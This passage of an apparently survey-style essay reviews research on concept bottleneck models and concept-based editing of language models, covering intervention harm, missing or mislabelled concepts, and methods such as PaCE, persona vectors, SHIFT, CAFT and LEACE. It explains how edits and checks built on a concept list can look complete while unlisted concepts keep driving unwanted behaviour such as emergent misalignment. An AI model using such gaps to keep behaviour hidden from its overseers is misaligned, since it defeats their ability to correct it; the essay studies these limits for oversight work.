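*Sufficiency* requires I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual then holds everything the input can add about the answer beyond the listed concepts.

*Localisation* requires the overwritten part to add as much information about the answer, beyond what the rest of the representation provides, as the true concept adds beyond the other concepts. If the residual held a second copy of "red head", changing the score for red heads would have little effect on the answer.

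To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers when every listed concept is set to its true value. Under certain assumptions, including that localisation already holds, minimising this penalty is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. The objective doesn't enforce localisation directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where it is corrected is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

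The main evidence comes from two versions of the bird photograph dataset. The complete version has 112 concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour, and the incomplete version keeps seven randomly chosen groups, with 22 concepts in total. On the complete version, every leaky model became more accurate as the researcher corrected its concepts, although some improved only slightly. On the incomplete version, several no longer improved, and the added penalty restored the effect of corrections.

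One of these models had 500 unnamed units beside its 22 concepts. With the penalty, it reached 73.3% accuracy before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's. The two models also relied on similar concepts. For an average species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the model with unnamed units shared only 2.0 with the strict bottleneck.

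Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a leaky model's explanation is partial, but so is a strict model's when the concept list is incomplete, and the leaky model is far more accurate. This argument is persuasive for someone choosing a classifier but helps an overseer less, because an omitted concept could act through the 500 unnamed units. Even if each unit has a small weight, together they may decide many answers, and none of the interpretability measures in the comparison shows what information they carry.

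### Corrections that make answers worse

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that sufficiency and localisation alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because much depends on how the model turns its representation into an answer. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved in October 2026 that there is no limit to how badly a correction can go.

They call the damage intervention harm. For a set S of concepts, let R<sub>S</sub> be the model's average loss after someone replaces its predictions for those concepts with the true values and leaves the residual alone. R<sub>∅</sub> is the average loss with no corrections. The harm is

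η(S) = R<sub>S</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>

and a correction is harmful when η(S) is above zero. (This η has nothing to do with the completeness score.) Harm is partial when S leaves out some of the listed concepts, as it usually will in practice, since nobody checks hundreds of concepts for every case.

The theorem takes any error rate p between 0 and 1/2 and any positive number n, however large. There is then a task and a model for which all of the following hold:

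- the model predicts the concept wrongly with probability p;
- localisation holds exactly;
- sufficiency fails only by −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which shrinks to zero as p does;
- correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least np.

Someone can therefore make p tiny, so that both conditions hold almost perfectly, and still make the harm arbitrarily large by increasing n.

The proof builds such a model. Let C be a listed concept and U an unlisted one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the right answer be Y = C + bU for some number b greater than 1. The model's guess Ĉ for C is wrong with probability p. Its residual Z stores whether U differs from Ĉ (1 if so, 0 if not) rather than U itself. The model recovers U by comparing Z with its value for C, then adds that value to bU.

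Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0. Since U and Ĉ match, Z = 0. The model recovers U correctly and answers 0, a squared error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 0, which signifies a match, so the model computes U as 1 and answers 11, a squared error of 100. In general, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from p to b²p, and setting b = √(n + 1) makes the harm exactly np.

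The size of the harm depends on the choice of loss. The model in this construction gives a wrong answer with probability p both before and after the correction, so a user who only counted wrong answers would see no change. The correction makes the errors larger, and they can grow without limit only because b can. The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

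Verghese and colleagues measured how often corrections do damage by training models in simulations with five listed concepts and two to 15 unlisted ones. They tried every combination of corrections in every order. In models with no special training, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harmful orders were more common when the answer depended more on the unlisted concepts.

They then drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 annotated bird attributes and estimated how much uncertainty about the species each set left. For each set they trained three models with a residual, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Across the three kinds of training, sets that left more uncertainty were associated with more harm from correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting every concept gave a slight average benefit of 0.0019 instead of a harm of 0.0198. But in 91.2% of the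 orders, the model still did worse at some point than it did with no corrections.

Their remedy is a further penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. During training, they pick a random set of already corrected concepts S and one more concept i, and penalise the increase in loss, if there is one:

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

This term cannot alter the concept predictions, so the model has to change its residual or the way it uses the corrections. With both penalties, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

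These harms are small. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than one hundred-millionth at any point. Even the 0.0054 corresponds to an average drop of about half a percent in the probability the model gives to the right species. An average over thousands of photographs can hide larger damage to a few, but the harm in the bird results is far smaller than the unlimited harm in the theorem. The bird results also come from correcting concepts in random order, and a person would probably start with the concepts that looked most important.

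Updating the residual along with the concept would address the cause more directly. In the worked example, recomputing Z after the correction would have given the right answer. Marcou and colleagues attempt this by having the model learn how its concepts and residual vary together, so that correcting a concept also shifts the parts of the residual linked to it. On the 22-concept bird list, correcting every concept raised accuracy above 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier given only the true concept values.

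Their model still needed a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. Without it, a model with 500 residual units was almost equally accurate however many concepts the researchers corrected, even though it predicted the concepts just as well. The update also cannot change anything in the residual that the model has not learned to link to a listed concept.

### Silently incomplete interventions

All these experiments measure corrections against known answers, but an overseer who wants to stop an unwanted behaviour may have only the vocabulary and a set of tests. The definition and worked example below are a synthesis of the results above, not taken from any of the papers.

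An intervention is silently incomplete when an omitted concept affects the target behaviour, the intervention leaves that concept's influence unchanged, and every check either uses the same vocabulary or ignores the residual. But an intervention meant only to stop a model from responding to one cue can be complete even if other cues still produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 prompts and shows an unwanted behaviour on some of them. Cue A, which is on the concept list, triggers the behaviour in 300 prompts. Cue B, which is not on the list, triggers it in another 50. No prompt contains both cues. An engineer then completely removes A's influence from the model.

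| Prompts | Number | Behaviour before the edit | Behaviour after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Cue B only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither cue | 650 | 0 | 0 |

The edited model passes every test built from the list. A probe for A finds nothing, and the 300 prompts with A no longer trigger the behaviour. The engineer may also check for side effects by confirming that the model responds as before to prompts without A. The 50 prompts with B pass this check because the edit did nothing to them. These 50 prompts, 14% of the original 350, still trigger the behaviour, and would do so even if the edit were mathematically guaranteed to have erased A.

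The engineer could detect the remaining cases by running the edited model on all 1,000 prompts, without sorting them by listed concept, and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The count is 50 here, whereas it would be zero if the edit were complete. Because the behaviour now occurs in 5% of the prompts, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one case about 95% of the time. If B triggered the behaviour in only one prompt in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 prompts for the same confidence.

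The engineer could also have found the gap before editing, by testing how well the list predicts the behaviour. For a single yes-or-no concept, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this that avoids training an extra network. Predicting the behaviour whenever A is present gives the right result for 950 of the 1,000 prompts. On Yeh and colleagues' scale, with the behaviour in place of the correct label and 50% as random guessing, that is a completeness score of 0.90. An engineer might accept that score as good enough, but would learn more from the 50 errors, because in every one the behaviour occurs without A.

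This calculation should use independent labels for whether A is present in a prompt, because the model's own score for A might also carry information about B, as the scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment did about the missing third concept. The list would then look complete even without B. Both checks also need prompts in which B occurs and a way to recognise the behaviour that does not depend on the list. If the model that supplied the list also writes the test prompts, B may be missing from those too.

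## Experiments in which the missing concept is known

The engineer in the worked example could count the remaining cases because the example specified which prompts contained cue B. Real datasets rarely include this kind of information. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels have errors and gaps. When a model does badly on such data, the cause could be its design, a wrong label or a concept nobody listed. To tell these causes apart, the researchers built a task whose rule they wrote themselves.

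### Glorps and Drents

The task is to sort pictures of robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two basic forms, such as a round or square head. Feet are either pointy or flat, and each kind comes in five visible shapes. The pictures are 32 pixels wide, too coarse for a classifier to detect knees better than chance.

Every robot gets a score:

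score = 6*n* + 8 (if the feet are pointy) − 3 (if it has knees) − 2 (if it has elbows) − 16.5

Here *n* is the number of these features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. A positive score favours Glorp and a negative one favours Drent, but the final label is slightly random. A robot gets the favoured label 89% of the time when its score is ±0.5, the closest to zero, and more than 99% of the time otherwise. Someone who knew every body part could classify 99% of robots correctly.

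The researchers compared five concept lists. The *oracle* list has seven concepts from the rule. The *discovered* list has the 12 concepts that annotators would write down after seeing only the training robots. The *machine-labelled* list has the same 12, but CLIP labels which robots show them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote the fourth list, and CLIP produced the fifth by ranking single words.

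Even the oracle list leaves out elbows, which have the smallest weight in the rule but decide many close cases. If all combinations of parts are equally common, someone who knows everything except the elbows can be right at most about 93% of the time under this rule.

Corrections came from three sources: the true concept values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which saw a larger version of each picture. The researchers corrected up to one, up to three or all of the concepts. They did this only for robots where a correction had a reasonable chance of changing the answer. The table shows the standard bottleneck's accuracy in percent and the average change in percentage points across those three limits. For the last three lists, the standard model is the kind Oikarinen and colleagues built.

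| Concept list | Accuracy before corrections | Change with true values | Change with simulated expert | Change with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5 | +7.4 | +2.6 | −0.8 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | +6.9 | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9 | −14.7 | −17.5 | −15.7 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | −7.7 | −14.2 | −26.6 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | −4.8 | −10.0 | −18.0 |

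### Feet that nobody listed

The training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes, so the discovered list has a concept for each of those six but none for pointy feet in general. In the test set, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes. For these robots, the correct answer to every foot question is "no", so the answers don't show whether their feet are pointy or flat.

After the researchers corrected every listed concept, the model classified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the oracle list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

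Two robots might each have a closed mouth and a round body but none of the other three features, no knees and no elbows. Both have feet of an unlisted shape, pointy on one and flat on the other. The robot with pointy feet scores 12 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp, while the one with flat feet scores −4.5 and is almost certainly a Drent. Their 12 concept values are identical, so once those values are correct, the standard model must give both robots the same answer, and no further correction can separate them.

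Under this rule, someone who knows neither the foot shape nor the elbows can be right at most about 77% of the time, again assuming all combinations are equally common. The corrected model had already reached that limit, so a better way of combining the listed concepts would not have helped.

An ordinary network trained without concepts reached 88%. The bottleneck reached 92.0% with the oracle list and every concept corrected, but only 85.7% with the discovered list. Replacing one broad concept with six narrow ones was therefore enough to remove the bottleneck's advantage over the ordinary network, which has no concepts to correct.

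### Three designs that could have filled the gap

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three designs that pass more than yes-or-no values to the final prediction. Any of them could have carried the missing foot shape, but none outperformed the ordinary network on the discovered list, even with perfect corrections. Because the researchers knew what was missing, they could look for why each design did no better.

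A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers. A probe trained on these numbers for robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones was 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the training run. The model had encoded the new shapes, but in a form that its final layer had not learned to use. An auditor who ran only the first probe could easily conclude that the model was using foot shape properly.

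A probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept as a bell curve. A correction replaces what the model extracted from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept the model can't detect, such as knees, training leaves those two vectors nearly identical. Correcting knees therefore discards information from the image and adds almost none. On the discovered list, supplying true values for up to three concepts lowered this model's accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%.

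An energy-based bottleneck uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the answer. Retraining it only to predict the answer raised its accuracy by about eight points, because learning the incomplete list of concepts had made the encoding less useful for that task.

### When true corrections make a model worse

Supplying the true concept values lowered accuracy on all three automated lists. With the list that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, accuracy fell from 72.7% without corrections to 64.1% when the researchers corrected every concept. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the corrections instead, accuracy fell to 41.1%. Half the robots are Glorps, so random guessing would average 50%.

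Correcting one of these models may change its answer to a concept question, and it also replaces the model's exact score with a standard high value for "yes" or a standard low one for "no". To separate the two effects, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers. If the model leaned towards "yes" on a concept, they entered "yes". This removed the exact scores without changing any answers.

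With the language model's list, this lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on the robots they corrected, the same amount as entering the true values did. With the single-word list, both kinds of correction lowered it by 5.2 points. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage, because their accuracy comes partly from fine differences in the scores, which are lost when a plain yes or no replaces each score. The test doesn't show what those differences encode. Some may be legitimate, such as how clearly a feature shows in the picture.

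The concept embedding model allows the concept lists to be compared with the design held fixed. On the oracle list, accuracy fell by 16.4 points with the model's own answers and rose by 18.0 with the true values, a difference of about 34 points. On the list from the language model, Gemini, accuracy fell by 5.1 points with the concept embedding model's own answers and by 3.7 with the true values, a difference of 1.4 points.

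Accuracy before corrections was a poor guide to the quality of a concept list. In another version of the task, only one robot in eight was a Drent. The standard model with the language model's list scored 87.5%, the same as it would have scored by calling every robot a Glorp. With the oracle list, it scored only 83.9% before corrections, but giving it the true value of every concept raised its accuracy to 97.3%.

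The researchers found a similar pattern in photographs. On images of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model that used seven clinician-annotated concepts from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model with CLIP's labels started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species, full correction raised the human-annotated model from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the CLIP-labelled one from 84.8% to 44.5%. Someone choosing between the bird models on their initial accuracy would therefore have picked the one that correction made worse. The bird figures come from a single training run, but the gap is very large.

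### Two correctors with the same score

On the oracle and discovered lists, the simulated expert and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each answered about 80% of concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, while Gemini's corrections gave it 11%.

The difference came almost entirely from knees. The expert was right about knees 80% of the time, the same as for every other concept. The language model was right about knees only half the time, and made up for it with higher accuracy on concepts the classifier could already detect. The classifier needed the most help with knees, because it couldn't detect them at all.

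The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the two sets of answers about knees. With the oracle list and at most one correction per robot, the expert's answers gave 88.6% accuracy before the swap and the language model's gave 83.9%. After the swap, the language model's answers gave 88.5% and the expert's 84.0%. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The two correctors would have scored the same on an average over all concepts, including the agreement statistics that people use to compare annotators.

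The knees example also shows how a reasonable-looking design decision can remove a concept without anyone noticing. Designers sometimes forbid a concept from counting in a direction that seems wrong to them. The researchers imagined a designer who assumed that knees could never count against a robot being a Glorp, and trained a model under that constraint. The true weight is negative, so the model gave knees a weight of zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On the test robots, the constrained model did better than the original before any corrections, because it no longer relied on a knee detector that was no better than chance. But a user who corrected "knees", which was still on the list, would have changed nothing, and correcting every concept improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original.

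Their second task, checking completed Sudoku boards, has a complete list of concepts. A board is valid if all nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks are valid, and those 27 conditions are the concepts. The model could pass uncertain boards to a person, and had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided itself. With clearly legible digits, it judged 97.5% of the conditions correctly, but it misjudged at least one condition on a quarter of the boards. Even when the researchers supplied all 27 true values, the standard model remained undecided on 42% of the boards it had passed to a person. It had not learned to combine the concepts properly, and gave a board with two broken conditions an 89% chance of being valid. A model may therefore work out the answer badly even when its concepts are enough to determine it.

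### Removing concepts from real collections

Researchers can also know which concepts are missing by deleting some from a collection that people have already annotated. Marcou and colleagues made their short lists of 22 bird concepts and nine animal concepts this way. The remaining bird concepts describe the bill, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. The remaining animal concepts were black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary, with nothing about size, horns or diet.

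The leaky model, a concept embedding model like the one in the robot experiment, lost almost no accuracy on the animals. Its concept scores also barely changed, so they didn't show that concepts were missing. The average probability that an image with a concept scored higher for it than an image without it was 99.4% with the full list and 99.3% with nine concepts. For the birds, it fell from 97.8% to 97.1%.

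One comparison did reveal the gap. With the nine animal concepts, the leaky model was almost 16 points more accurate than a linear classifier given their true values, so it must have been using something else as well. An auditor could make this comparison without knowing which concept was missing, provided the listed concepts had reliable labels. But the same comparison would not have revealed the gap in the short bird list. There, the leaky model was about 20 points less accurate than such a classifier, even though it was 17 points more accurate than the strict model, which could use only the listed concepts.

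Marcou and colleagues' own model learns how listed concepts and unnamed units vary together, and these links differ from one photograph to the next. The researchers suggest that comparing them could also help people work out what an unnamed unit represents. They have not yet tried to recover a deleted concept this way.

The results from the animal and robot experiments seem to conflict on whether extra capacity can make up for a missing concept. The most likely explanation is the training data. Marcou and colleagues deleted names but kept the photographs, so their models could still learn from horns and hooves without having words for them. Skirzyński and colleagues withheld the four foot shapes, so their models had never seen an example. If this is right, the omissions that lower accuracy tend to be of concepts the model also failed to learn. An overseer should worry more about concepts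 that the model has learned but the list lacks, which accuracy is least likely to reveal.

### Listed concepts with wrong labels

A concept can also be on the list but have the wrong labels. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by randomly flipping a share of the yes-or-no labels for the 112 bird concepts before training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

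| Labels flipped | Concepts | Species | Species, after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 |

Correcting the concepts after training can't fully repair the damage, because the part of the model that predicts species from concepts also learned from the wrong labels. At 40% label noise, a model with every concept corrected did worse than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels.

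The column for concepts reports an average, which hides large losses on some concepts. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model was right about those concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all in the less accurate group.

These models learned the concepts and the species separately. When Park and colleagues trained both parts together, species accuracy held up much better but concept accuracy did not. On the animal photographs, with 40% of labels flipped, the model still named the right animal 81.7% of the time, down from 88.8%, while its concept accuracy fell to 57.4%. Someone checking only the answers would have seen a modest decline and missed that the model's stated reasons were often wrong.

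The concepts damaged by bad labels tended to have the least certain scores. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the ten least certain concepts for each bird raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten chosen at random. This method can't identify a missing concept, because a missing concept has no score.

Random flips are a poor imitation of a language model's mistakes, though. Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to label each bird species for the existing concepts. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them still reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for human labels. (Coin tosses would match about half of all yes-or-no labels, so the 21.8% probably comes from a stricter measure than simple agreement.) Flipping just 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy far more. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT gave one answer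 per species. If it wrongly assigns a red bill to every bird of one species, the "red bill" score can still help to identify that species, so accuracy hardly suffers even though the concept's name is wrong.

### From planted gaps to real vocabularies

In all these experiments, such as the swap of answers about knees, the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. This lets them identify causes, which studies of finished vocabularies usually can't do.

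The experiments can't show how common the failures are in real vocabularies. In the robot experiment, 40% of the test robots had unlisted feet because Skirzyński and colleagues chose to withhold four of the ten foot shapes. They describe their benchmarks as tools for diagnosing models rather than ranking them, and expect a finding to apply to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. They also warn that accuracy on real data may be lower.

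Which concepts are deleted matters as much as how many. Many bird concepts are closely related, such as breast colour and underparts colour, so a random deletion like the one behind the short bird list often leaves a close substitute. A language model might instead miss a whole subject, including every concept that could have served as a substitute. Experiments with random deletions would then understate the harm from such omissions.

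These models also learned their vocabularies during training. Many overseers describe a model only after it has been trained, and that model was not trained to organise its computation around their list. The experiments provide little evidence about how well a list fits such a model.

Detecting the missing concept is also easier here than in practice. The gap between 77% and 92% accuracy appears only when someone sorts the robots by whether their feet are on the list, and nobody working from the discovered list alone would think to do that. They would see an overall accuracy of 85.7%, about two points below an ordinary network, and might attribute the difference to the accuracy usually lost in making a model interpretable.

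Altering real examples instead of inventing a task can close some of this gap. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 bird images, replacing one attribute of a known species with a different one. Concept models struggled to identify the right concepts in these images. Such a test can show whether a score depends on the named feature or just on the species that usually has it, but only for attributes that someone has thought to replace.

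## Editing a model through a supplied list of concepts

Editing an ordinary language model by naming concepts requires first matching each name to something inside the model. Four methods do this differently, and each can lose a concept at a different step.

### A dictionary of 40,000 words

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) started with the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each word, and the inspected model's activity on those scenarios gave a direction for the word at each layer. For each task, such as making answers less toxic, GPT-4 then marked the words as benign or undesirable.

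When a prompt arrives, PaCE breaks the activation *z* at each layer into

z = c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub> + r

where each v is a word's direction, each c is the amount of it present, and r is whatever the directions don't account for. A penalty keeps most of the amounts at zero. PaCE sets the amounts for undesirable words to zero, adds everything else back together, including r, and passes the result to the next layer.

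The large dictionary helps protect benign concepts. If the directions for "red" and "apple" overlap, removing everything along "red" from "red apple" also removes part of "apple". PaCE avoids this by first estimating how much of each concept is present.

Luo and colleagues keep the remainder r because it may hold something useful, such as grammar, but unlisted concepts also remain in it. Suppose an activation consists of a single unlisted harmful concept of length 1, and its cosine with a listed harmful concept is 0.6. If we ignore the penalty and all other directions, PaCE removes 0.6 of the listed concept and passes a remainder of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 to the next layer. Concepts can also be missed earlier, because texts from 1961 don't contain "deepfake" and GPT-4 may mark a harmful word as benign.

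Luo and colleagues tested the edit on prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from the unedited model, and a separate scorer rated the new answers for safety. On prompts about physical harm, the average safety score rose from 22.6% to 80.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 13.6% to 99.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 43.4% to 37.1% for the smaller model and from 54.9% to 54.1% for the larger one.

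The scorer doesn't use PaCE's dictionary, so it can detect harm from an unlisted concept but can't identify the concept. Luo and colleagues also built up the method in stages on the smaller model. Safety rose from 50.2% with a small dictionary of emotions to 57.6% with 10,000 concepts. The largest single gain, from 65.1% to 76.5%, came from removing the 50 concepts that GPT-4 ranked as most undesirable. GPT-4's ranking therefore matters at least as much as the length of the list.

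### Traits described in words

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, need only a written description of a trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. *Persona Matters* (2026) reuses the procedure with five versions of each instruction and 20 questions per trait. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers, and only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence count. The vector is the usual difference of averages, between answers with the trait and answers with its opposite, and people can use it to suppress or monitor the trait.

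A trait that nobody describes gets no vector, and a form of the trait that the instructions never elicit doesn't affect the average. The test may well have the same gaps. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the original work supplies the contrasting instructions, evaluation questions and judge's instructions for sycophancy and hallucination as one package. A kind of flattery that its writers overlooked could be missing from all three.

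Even a listed trait can get a poor direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example pair that contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. The pair is meant to isolate formality, but the two messages also differ in reader and medium.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares fixed vectors calculated in different ways for the same persona traits, at the same level of coherence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of averages gave a trait score of 49.8, while a vector fitted by minimising squared error gave 89.0. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference of averages did slightly better, at 74.8 against 71.6. A formula that works well in one model can therefore give a weak edit in another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds that the standard procedure fails to extract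 a direction for some traits that a model does represent, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the trait is absent.

### Features that a judge calls irrelevant

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted concept in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the labels gave no indication that profession was the intended distinction.

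The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that strongly affected the classifier's decisions. They read the passages that activated each feature, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. One, for example, promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from both professions. The table shows accuracy in percent. For gender, 50 is chance and lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on profession for the worst-scoring of the four groups.

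| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The further training used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. The classifier could have gone back to using gender, but its accuracy on gender fell slightly instead.

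Concepts can be missing from the list before the judge sees it. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a judge can't reject a feature that the autoencoder never learned. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that an autoencoder specialised for the subject found additional features and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. This gain is consistent with the earlier list having missed relevant features, but the judge seems to have changed as well. The 76.0% is identical to Marks and colleagues' result with human judgement, whereas the new method chose features by their measured effect on gender predictions.

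Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It saw five passages that activated a feature and the five words the feature most promoted, and rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They measured success as

(accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

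By this measure, Marks and colleagues' original edit scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Claude often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept. Missing a link to gender can leave a gender feature in the classifier, and missing a link to profession can lead the edit to delete something useful. After the researchers refined the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled, Claude's agreement with them was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

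Scores with and without Claude's filter correlated at 0.81 across autoencoders, so the filter makes little difference to which autoencoder scores best. However, the correlation doesn't show that Claude is right about any particular feature.

### Directions blocked during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, edits a model during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for training data that could teach an unwanted behaviour along with the intended task. At each training step, the method removes activity along chosen directions, both when the model computes its answer and when the training signal passes back through it. The model has to learn the task without using those directions.

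*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the directions by comparing the original model with a copy that has already learned the unwanted behaviour. A person then interprets the main differences and decides which to block. This judgement is needed because blocking the largest differences without interpreting them removes the unwanted behaviour but also destroys the intended task. The person can still miss an unwanted direction by misreading it or considering it harmless, which leaves it available during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes inferring the unwanted direction from how training changes the model's weights, which requires no labels.

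Editing succeeds if the finished model keeps the wanted behaviour and lacks the unwanted one on new kinds of prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with several alternatives in nine setups and five model families. In one setup, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful answers that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Averaged over the nine setups, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than their own methods, but results varied greatly and the uncertainty ranges were wide.

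*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether CAFT could reduce the traces that narrow finetuning leaves in a model's activations. Blocking five directions at a middle layer reduced them modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model.

### What erasure along a direction can promise

Researchers had encountered partial removal long before these methods. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated a gender direction in word embeddings from ten pairs of male and female words, and removed it from every word that isn't gendered by definition. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he". A 2018 method trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number that users could discard.

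Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined which words remained similar to each other after these edits. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original bias of 99.9% of the words before the 2016 edit and 92.5% after it. For the 2018 method, the figure was 85.6%. They concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. Both methods had defined bias by the direction they removed, so checking that direction made the edits look far more complete than they were.

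Later work established exactly what a linear edit can guarantee. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a set of labels exactly when every labelled group has the same average activation. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W<sup>+</sup>PW(x − μ)

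Here μ is the overall average. W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P selects the part that correlates with the labels, and W<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. The researchers also apply the edit to every layer in turn. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

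The guarantee covers only linear prediction of the labels someone supplied. Erasing labelled gender may also remove part of an unlabelled concept that correlates with it, but the guarantee doesn't cover that concept. It also doesn't cover nonlinear prediction. For example, if one group's activations are all at 0 and the other's are split evenly between −1 and 1, both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds even though distance from 0 identifies the group perfectly.

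The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The aim was to share numerical representations of the images for diagnosing collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, or chance, on the data used to calculate the edit. LEACE ensures that score by construction, so it is not evidence that the tube can't be detected in other ways. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit.

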